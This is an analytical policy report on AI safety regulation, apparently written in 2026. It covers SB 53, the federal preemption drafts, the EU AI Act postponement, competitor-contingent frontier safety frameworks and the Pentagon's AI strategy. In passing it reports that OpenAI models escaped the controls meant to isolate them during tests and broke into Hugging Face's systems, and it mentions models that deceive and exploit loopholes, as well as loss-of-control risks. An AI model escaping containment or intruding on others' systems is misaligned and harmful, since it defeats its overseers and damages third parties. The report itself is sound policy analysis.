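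SB 53 doesn't seem to have slowed the industry much. The leading companies published their plans and kept releasing more capable models in 2026. In October, Hashim (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might become fully able to improve itself the following year. Nobody can observe how fast the companies would have moved without the law, but a large slowdown would be hard to reconcile with that forecast.

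There is less evidence on whether SB 53 has made anyone safer. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published plan required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the plan. Under the law, a company largely chooses the promises that the state then enforces. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold. A fine that small won't slow a company down and may not deter it from breaking the law.

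### The federal bills of 2026

The federal proposals of 2026 differ from the moratorium in an important way, because they would replace the state laws with national rules:

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Almost all laws specifically regulating AI, for ten years | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws "targeting the development of AI models", for three years | Large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks |
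| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI | Outside evaluators, and a power to block models through the courts |

The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and in July they introduced a bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* gives the draft's wording, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers the Senate draft.

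The Anthropic draft drew the most criticism, partly because the company had built its reputation on supporting strong safety rules. Anthropic had been circulating it privately in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

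Both the FRONTIER Act and the Anthropic draft rely on outside evaluators. Under the Anthropic draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. But he credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that does AI research.

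One clause of the draft would require a court, before blocking a model, to consider the harm that the order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft includes no matching duty to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In the terms used earlier, judges would have to count B, the benefits that a constraint postpones, but not Δp × D, the expected harm that it prevents. The danger would matter only in deciding whether the government had met the threshold that allows a judge to act.

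Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a defence quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't constrain regulation. Unlike Cruz, Cimino defends preemption as a concession made to get a federal law, so his case depends on whether that law is good enough to justify losing the state laws. Mowshowitz thinks this draft was not good enough.

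None of these proposals had become law by late October. In November, proposals for stronger federal legislation became part of the wider dispute over slowing frontier AI.

### Would fifty sets of rules slow anyone down?

The best case for federal preemption rests on the problems with state AI laws themselves, not on competition with China. Each state can define the same thing differently, and a small company that sells hiring software nationwide would have to understand every definition. Because so many AI companies are in California, its laws can also set policy for people in other states who never voted for its legislators. And states lack the classified intelligence needed to judge some of the worst risks, such as whether a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) treats the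 issue as a debate about national security and economic dominance as well as federalism.

Complying with multiple state rules would probably cost frontier developers a modest amount. If all fifty states demanded separate safety testing, and each state's tests cost $25 million a year, as Scott Alexander estimates, the total would be $1.25 billion, or 5% of GPT-6's likely cost. An American company would lose eight to sixteen days, by his method of converting money into time. If one state's law cost $25 million and the other 49 were close copies that each cost a tenth as much, the company would lose one or two days.

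This estimate leaves out the indirect burdens that Rohit Krishnan stresses, and it assumes that companies can release a model without a state's permission. A single state that required prior approval and took six months to grant it would delay a company more than fifty disclosure laws would. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require prior approval. SB 1047 didn't either, but it would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have caused a long delay, though mainly for models dangerous enough to justify one. The more serious objection on grounds of speed was that the bill's vague standard might also have made companies cautious about safe models.

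Conflicting rules burden businesses that use AI more than those that build frontier models. If Alexander is right about China's strategy, fifty different laws on AI in hiring or lending could affect the competition. This is a better argument about China than the one OpenAI made, but it supports common national rules for those uses rather than ten years without any.

The national security argument also depends on what replaces the state laws. Cimino's precedents for preemption were nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, where a federal agency examines the product in detail before anyone can use it. Those precedents support preemption by a demanding federal regime, which neither the moratorium nor OpenAI's voluntary partnership offered. States can also defer to federal rules without Congress forcing them to. SB 53, for example, allows companies to meet its incident-reporting duty by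 following a federal rule that California has recognised as equivalent.

### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes a thorough case against dropping AI rules for the sake of a race. He calls the idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would help win it. He says it would only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow companies down appreciably, and getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

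Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. This happened despite America's lead in computing power and its nearly twelvefold advantage in private investment. Abiri attributes it to cheaper training, published research, leaks and researchers changing jobs, which all spread knowledge quickly.

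The MMLU figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that get almost every question right must score about the same, even if one is much better at harder work. Some technological leads have also lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson, who agree with Abiri about the race, cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories and practical manufacturing knowledge that are hard to copy. If computing power becomes the main limit on AI, an American lead could last longer than Abiri expects.

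A lead might also last if AI begins to improve itself, since a small advantage could then compound. Arbel and Tokson reply that progress usually brings diminishing returns, and that hardware and electricity would limit how fast AI could improve. China is strong in electricity, but the United States has far more AI chips, so their reply doesn't show that the leader would lose its advantage.

Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is mixed. Britain's financial regulator ran a "sandbox" in which firms could test products under supervision, and those firms got authorisation 40% faster than usual. But a sandbox gives selected firms an easier route, so its success partly confirms that the ordinary route was slow. The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and other reforms. That supports the case for well-funded regulators, but a ten-month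 review would still be slow for AI.

Abiri also gives an example from China, where regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they assessed it. This refutes the idea that Chinese companies face no rules, but it also shows that requiring approval can delay a product by half a year. Abiri accepts that bad regulation can do real damage, and mentions the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He argues that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one. This is a good argument against the moratorium, which would have blocked well-designed and badly designed laws alike, but each new rule would still have to be judged separately.

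The third condition is the most important, because a country could accept some drag if speed made it safer. Abiri argues that rapid development without safeguards spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and eventually produces systems that nobody can control. He also considers the reply that democracies must build AGI first so that it reflects their values. He answers that being first achieves little if others can steal the system and remove its safeguards. (He wrongly cites Llama 3 as a model that leaked. Meta released it openly, and the model that leaked was the first LLaMA, in 2023.) Another reply is that researchers need frontier systems to learn how to make them safe. Abiri points out that researchers already have access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, and still can't reliably fix them.

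The best reply to Abiri uses his own claim that capabilities spread quickly. If Chinese developers soon match whatever American companies build, a law that binds only Americans gives limited protection against a dangerous capability, because a Chinese developer might reproduce it a few months later and publish the model. Fast diffusion therefore makes both an American lead and a purely American safeguard less valuable. The safeguard could still prevent accidents with American models and allow time to build defences, which may be enough to justify a law that delays American companies by a few days. A law that delayed them by many months would need a matching commitment from China, and Abiri finds that both governments have so far resisted binding limits.

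## The postponement of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

An amendment to the European Union's AI Act postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems by 12 to 16 months. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the largest part of the Act was due to apply. The Americans who wanted to block state AI laws said they feared losing a lead in frontier AI. The EU has no such lead, but it has also relaxed its rules in the name of competitiveness.

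### What the rules require

The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses and places its most detailed duties on two kinds of high-risk system. The first, listed in Annex III, makes or influences important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, education, welfare and policing. The second, covered by Annex I, is AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

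A company that sells a high-risk system must identify and reduce its risks, check the data behind it for bias, document how it works, and make sure a person can oversee it. For instance, the maker of a program that ranks job applicants would have to check whether it marks women down, tell employers how accurate it is, and let a recruiter overrule it.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not change that date. So the postponement gives little direct help to a European company trying to build a frontier model. It mostly helps companies that sell or use AI for particular tasks.

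### The digital omnibus

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have applied once technical standards or other guidance were available, or on set final dates if they were not. On 7 May 2026, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to drop the link to standards and guidance and have the duties apply on the final dates.

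| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

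Fixed dates let companies plan. They also remove the reason that opponents of the duties would have had, under the Commission's version, to let the standards run late. The drawback is that the duties won't start any sooner if the standards arrive early.

The amendment weakens some other duties. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. AI in machinery moves from the Act's main high-risk rules to machinery law. But the amendment also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gives existing image and text generators four months to start marking their output, rather than the six the Commission had proposed.

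### Why the Union delayed

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He called for €750–800 billion of extra investment a year and blamed Europe's weak growth on causes including expensive energy, scarce venture capital and a single market still divided by national rules. He also criticised the burden of EU technology law, including the AI Act. A year later he said that the Union should pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the omnibus package as a response to Draghi's report, intended to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for smaller ones by 2029.

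US Vice President Vance told Europeans at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The Commission traces its proposal to a policy paper on simplification dated the same day as the speech, so Vance can't have started the programme. American pressure continued through 2025, with threats of tariffs over European digital rules. This pressure may have made a delay more attractive. The official reasons don't mention it, but they probably wouldn't have mentioned it even if it did.

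In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause or grace period. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), which 52 organisations and experts signed a few days later, urged the Commission to keep to that position. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

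Meanwhile, the Act's technical standards missed another deadline. The Act sets general goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the technical details to European standards bodies. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Many member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text, gives these delays as the reason for the new dates and argues that keeping the old ones would have raised costs too much.

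The lack of official standards was a real problem. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Without one, it has to decide for itself how much testing is enough and hope that a regulator agrees, which is hardest for small firms. Even the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS), which oversee privacy law, accepted in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) that some of the reasons for delay might be "at least partially objective".

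But the missing standards didn't make a long delay necessary. Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, argued this in a statement that the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (2026), sent to the Dutch Senate. The standards are voluntary, so the legal duties never depended on them. The Act also allowed the Commission to issue its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards did not appear. Writing those would have taken time too, though perhaps less than 16 months.

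The missing standards probably explain most of the postponement. Had the standards been ready, the Commission would have found it much harder to justify reversing its July position. The campaign for competitiveness better explains why the Commission chose delay over common specifications, and why the same bill loosened duties that had nothing to do with standards, such as staff training. The companies' letter supported this campaign, and Draghi gave it authority. Vance's speech seems to have mattered least.

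### The harms left uncovered

About 40 organisations wrote to the EU's legislators in April 2026, when negotiations were about to start. In the letter, published by the digital rights network EDRi (2026), they complained that people would go without timely protection from biometric identification and from AI in schools. Equinet and ENNHRI raised the same concern about hiring, credit and law enforcement. Amnesty International warned in *EU* of discriminatory profiling in welfare and policing, and AlgorithmWatch pointed out in *The AI Omnibus* that public services, employers and migration authorities already use such systems.

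The Dutch tax authority looked for childcare benefit fraud with an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The Act's requirements to check data for bias and keep a person in charge are meant to catch such failures before a system goes into use.

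Privacy and discrimination law still give people some protection in the meantime. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax authority under existing law, but only years after the damage. The AI Act's main advantage over those laws is that its rules apply before harm occurs.

For some systems the gap will last longer than 16 months. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their makers change the design significantly. Under the final text, a company that has sold even one unit by then can go on selling identical ones. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) predicts that companies will rush systems out before December 2027 for this reason. The data protection authorities had also warned that a delay would leave more systems outside the rules, according to Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital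 Omnibus*. The exemption is less useful for software that changes often, and the 2024 Act gives systems meant for public authorities only until August 2030. But a private employer could use an unchanged hiring program under the exemption for many years.

The critics did win one important concession. A company whose system falls in a listed area can declare that the system is not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow task. The Commission wanted to stop making such companies register their systems in a public database. EDPB and EDPS (2026) objected that this would encourage companies to claim the exemption without good reason. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement, although ECNL says the database will no longer show why a company claims the exemption or where it offers the system.

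The Commission had defended the amendments in its proposal, before most of these objections were made. It argued that the amendments would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights because they did not change the substance of the requirements or the range of systems covered. It also said it had not written an impact assessment because the changes were technical and there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

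The first claim holds for the period after the duties begin, but a safeguard that starts 16 months late protects nobody during those months. The second is hard to accept. Common specifications were an option, and so was the data protection authorities' suggestion of keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. An impact assessment could have compared both with a general delay. The Commission estimated what businesses and public bodies would save, but not the harm the delay might cause.

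### Did the Act hold European AI back?

The high-risk duties can't have directly put Europe behind, because they have never applied. The gap is also older than the Act. Draghi's report noted that about 70% of the foundation models developed since 2017, the large general models that other AI products run on, came from the United States. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

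The evidence for the other causes is better. By Draghi's figures, funds in the EU raise 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for American funds, and European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that the remaining barriers between EU countries hold back trade in services as much as a 110% tariff would. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, while OpenAI had announced a round of up to $40 billion that spring. A lighter AI Act would do little to close a gap of that size.

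The Commission expected the omnibus to save between €297 million and €433 million, about 0.05% of the extra annual investment that Draghi wanted. The estimate counts administrative costs but not projects that companies never start, the kind of loss that Rohit Krishnan worries about in the American debate.

Rules can also do harm before they apply, if investors expect them to be expensive. There is some evidence that European digital law has discouraged new products. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. The GDPR covers far more businesses than the high-risk rules do, but its effect on apps shows that the worry is reasonable. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the AI Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the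 omnibus only bought time. If she is right, the Union should have changed the duties, because companies will face much the same ones in December 2027.

The duties also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU, so they give foreign sellers little advantage there. The competitiveness argument is stronger for businesses that use AI, because a European bank or manufacturer that adopts it more slowly than a foreign competitor could lose sales at home and abroad. That might justify simpler rules for some uses if there were evidence that these particular duties slow adoption, but the delay means there won't be direct evidence for a while.

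### Leaders and followers

OpenAI and President Trump say that the United States must not lose its lead, while European politicians and companies say that Europe must not fall further behind. A country in the middle could say both. Because countries can make this argument from any position in the race, a country's position alone isn't enough to justify relaxing a safety constraint.

When the gap between rivals is wide, a short delay is unlikely to change who wins, and this applies to Europe's lag as it does to the American lead. So the more a speaker stresses how far behind Europe is, the weaker the rival version of the argument becomes. A follower can still argue that each month of slower progress makes its people poorer or its hospitals worse, but that is the benefit version, and it needs an estimate of how many months the rule would delay progress and what those months are worth.

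Leaders and followers can also give each other reasons to relax their rules. Vance presented European regulation as a mistake to avoid, and Europeans pointed to American growth when they asked for a pause. If the United States now cites Europe's postponement as a reason to relax its own rules, and the EU then cites the American change, the result will be the kind of spiral of deregulation across countries that Abiri describes.

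## Company safety rules that loosen when a competitor moves first

Companies can also give each other reasons to relax their rules, and the leading AI developers have written this possibility into their safety policies. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, state which AI capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards each one requires. The nonprofit METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one.

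OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) is a typical example. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for instance, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

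The safety plans that California's SB 53 requires are frameworks of this kind.

### OpenAI's clause

When it announced the framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full clause is a little broader, because a rival's developing such a system is enough, even without a release. It also sets conditions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if:

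- it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did
- it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it stays more protective than the other developer, and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the one-sentence version of the announcement, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence. The conditions answer part of that criticism because, as written, they rule out copying a careless rival.

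A less-noticed passage has no such conditions. Before a release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models with the same dangerous ability and whatever protects them. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without any public announcement. The committee only advises, and the chief executive or someone they name makes the final decision.

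OpenAI started rewriting the framework in August 2026 but still applied these thresholds when it assessed its Astra model on 1 September.

### What became of Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's first policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to a passage quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Earlier versions let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers ignored similar ones. But many outsiders thought the pause was binding, and some say Anthropic employees told them it was.

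Anthropic dropped the commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Once AI can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and search the logs for security threats. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that every developer should be able to make a strong argument that even the best-equipped governments couldn't steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic writes of these industry-wide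 recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix adds some promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
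| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. This happens if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation.

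OpenAI starts with strict requirements and may loosen them when a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts with weaker ones and tightens them when it is ahead or its rivals are careful. Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead is valuable because it commits the company to using some of its lead for precautions. But Anthropic has made no firm promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, the situation in which the race model described earlier predicts the most danger.

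The promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That evidence will be hard to get because competitors keep much of their research secret, and if Anthropic isn't sure who is ahead, the promise doesn't apply. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, and writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

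These definitions became important that same month. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this claim on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. The company was still "evaluating the implications".

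### Google DeepMind's version

The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework contained a broader condition than OpenAI's. The company said that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It didn't specify what a rival would have to do before it could depart from those protocols.

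Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) replaced a September 2025 edition. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, credits it with a higher security standard, including measures against insiders and well-funded attackers. The review also calls the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability. If so, outsiders would have trouble telling whether a rival's behaviour had affected the company's decisions.

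### Does one company's restraint make a difference?

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards and others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic is in effect claiming that the reduction in disaster risk from one company's restraint, Δp in the inequality at the start of this report, is close to zero or even negative.

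Whether a company adds risk by loosening its safeguards to match a competitor's depends on the kind of harm. Suppose company A blocks 90% of attempts to use its model for a weapon and company B blocks 80%. If the two models are equally capable, attackers will go to B, and 20% of their attempts will succeed. If A loosens its safeguards to B's level, 20% will still succeed. A's stricter safeguards only protected against attackers who didn't know about B or couldn't get access to it.

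Now suppose the danger is that a company loses control of its own AI, with a 10% chance at company A and an independent 20% chance at company B. The chance of at least one such disaster is 28%. If A loosens its precautions to B's level, that chance rises to 36%. Even if B's risk were 50%, A's stricter precautions would lower the combined risk from 60% to 55%. The companies' argument is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, yet both OpenAI and Anthropic apply it to AI that automates AI research, where loss of control is one of the main worries.

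The argument also depends on how much influence a careful company has over its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this influence as a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He believes this works best for the leading company, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

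If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they may also copy its retreats. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. He reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. Anthropic can reply that a promise it expected to abandon under pressure wasn't protecting anyone, and that it is more honest to admit this early. But it gave up the promise based on a forecast about its rivals, since by its own account the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen".

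### How a shared standard can ratchet down

Two companies can weaken each other's safeguards even if neither starts out careless. Suppose that A and B each block 90% of attempted misuse, and that attackers use whichever company has weaker safeguards. Each company's rules allow it to loosen its safeguards to the level it believes the other has. If each knows the other's true level, neither can loosen its own.

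But suppose each underestimates the other by 5 points, perhaps because a rival's failures make the news while many of its safeguards stay secret. They then take turns:

| Step | What the company believes | A blocks | B blocks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| A loosens | B blocks 85% | 85% | 90% | 15% |
| B loosens | A blocks 80% | 85% | 80% | 20% |
| A loosens | B blocks 75% | 75% | 80% | 25% |
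| B loosens | A blocks 70% | 75% | 70% | 30% |

At each step, the company that loosens its safeguards thinks it is adding no danger, because attackers could supposedly do just as well with its rival's AI. After four steps, the share of attacks that succeed has tripled, even though both companies have followed their rules. The rules don't require either company to restore its safeguards, so even a temporary lapse at one could permanently lower the standard at both.

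The numbers are invented, and real companies wouldn't change their safeguards this mechanically. The example still helps readers judge the conditions companies attach to their clauses.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows the decline in standards. Suppose A and B each underestimate the other's standard by 5 points. If each had to stay 2 points above its estimate, every step would lower the standard by 3 points instead of 5. A 5-point margin would stop the decline. OpenAI doesn't specify a margin, so its promise protects people only to the extent that it knows what its rivals are doing.

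An inspector with access to both companies could correct their estimates. With an error of 1 point and a margin of 2, neither company could loosen anything. Zinner reports, for example, that METR reviewed an unredacted section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and thought the public version understated how much AI progress was speeding up. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. However, Anthropic has to commission such a review only if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, asks for one. Inspectors would also need similar access to Anthropic's competitors to stop the ratchet.

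If neither company could go below a fixed floor of 80%, the decline would end there. Anthropic has something like this floor for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. It promises to maintain or improve its current protections for these models whatever others do. But a company can change its own floor. Anthropic's board can approve changes after consulting the trust, and the company revised the policy four times in the five months after version 3.0. Two of those revisions changed the threshold for automated research. Others strengthened outside checks, for instance by letting the trust request external reviews, so revisions don't always weaken the policy. A law could set a floor that companies can't change, but SB 53 leaves the level of protection largely up to them.

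If A had to give public notice before loosening its rules, B could point out that it really blocks 90%, and critics and regulators would have time to object. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a change but doesn't promise advance warning. Notice can also do harm, because B would learn that A is about to loosen its rules and would have a reason to follow.

Anthropic has also added an internal check. Normally the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve its risk reports. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the trust must approve too. The company must also explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument harder to use casually, but the people approving it still work for or oversee a company that benefits from going ahead.

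### What companies have done under pressure

There is no well-known case of OpenAI invoking its clause, and doing so would have required a public announcement. Competition can also shorten safety testing without any change to the written rules, and this problem is better documented.

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o because executives wanted to launch it before Google's annual developer conference. Staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. OpenAI told the Washington Post that the launch had been stressful but that the company hadn't cut corners. In April 2025, days before OpenAI published its new framework, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting days instead of the months they once had, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had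 made its tests more efficient. That may be true of some tests, but automation doesn't give outside experts more time to look for dangers nobody has thought of.

OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model despite competition. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model and paused some work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models had also got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That is a large overhead to accept while rivals are close, and much more than the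 2% of training costs that Scott Alexander allowed for proposed American safety laws.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any model got that far, but it started the rewrite only after Astra had come close to the threshold. It was therefore deciding how strict its rules should be when it already had a commercially valuable model they would apply to.

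## The Pentagon's case for speed over caution

The rival version of the argument is official policy in the American military. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, tells its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Secretary Pete Hegseth, who issued the memorandum on 9 January, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins".

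He gave several orders on that basis:

- The newest commercial AI models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" should have the power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
- Officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war" and clear away "blockers", among which he listed problems with testing and certification.
- Within 180 days, new AI contracts should permit "any lawful use".

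Hegseth also asked for monthly figures on how fast his flagship projects deploy AI, but the public part of the memorandum does not require anyone to count mistakes.

The sentence about alignment compares total risks, but the Barrier Removal Board has to judge marginal effects. Before skipping a two-week test of one system, the board needs to know what the test is likely to catch and what an enemy could do during the delay. And since no AI is perfectly aligned, the board also needs to know how bad a flaw has to be to justify waiting, which the sentence doesn't specify.

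### What slowness costs in war

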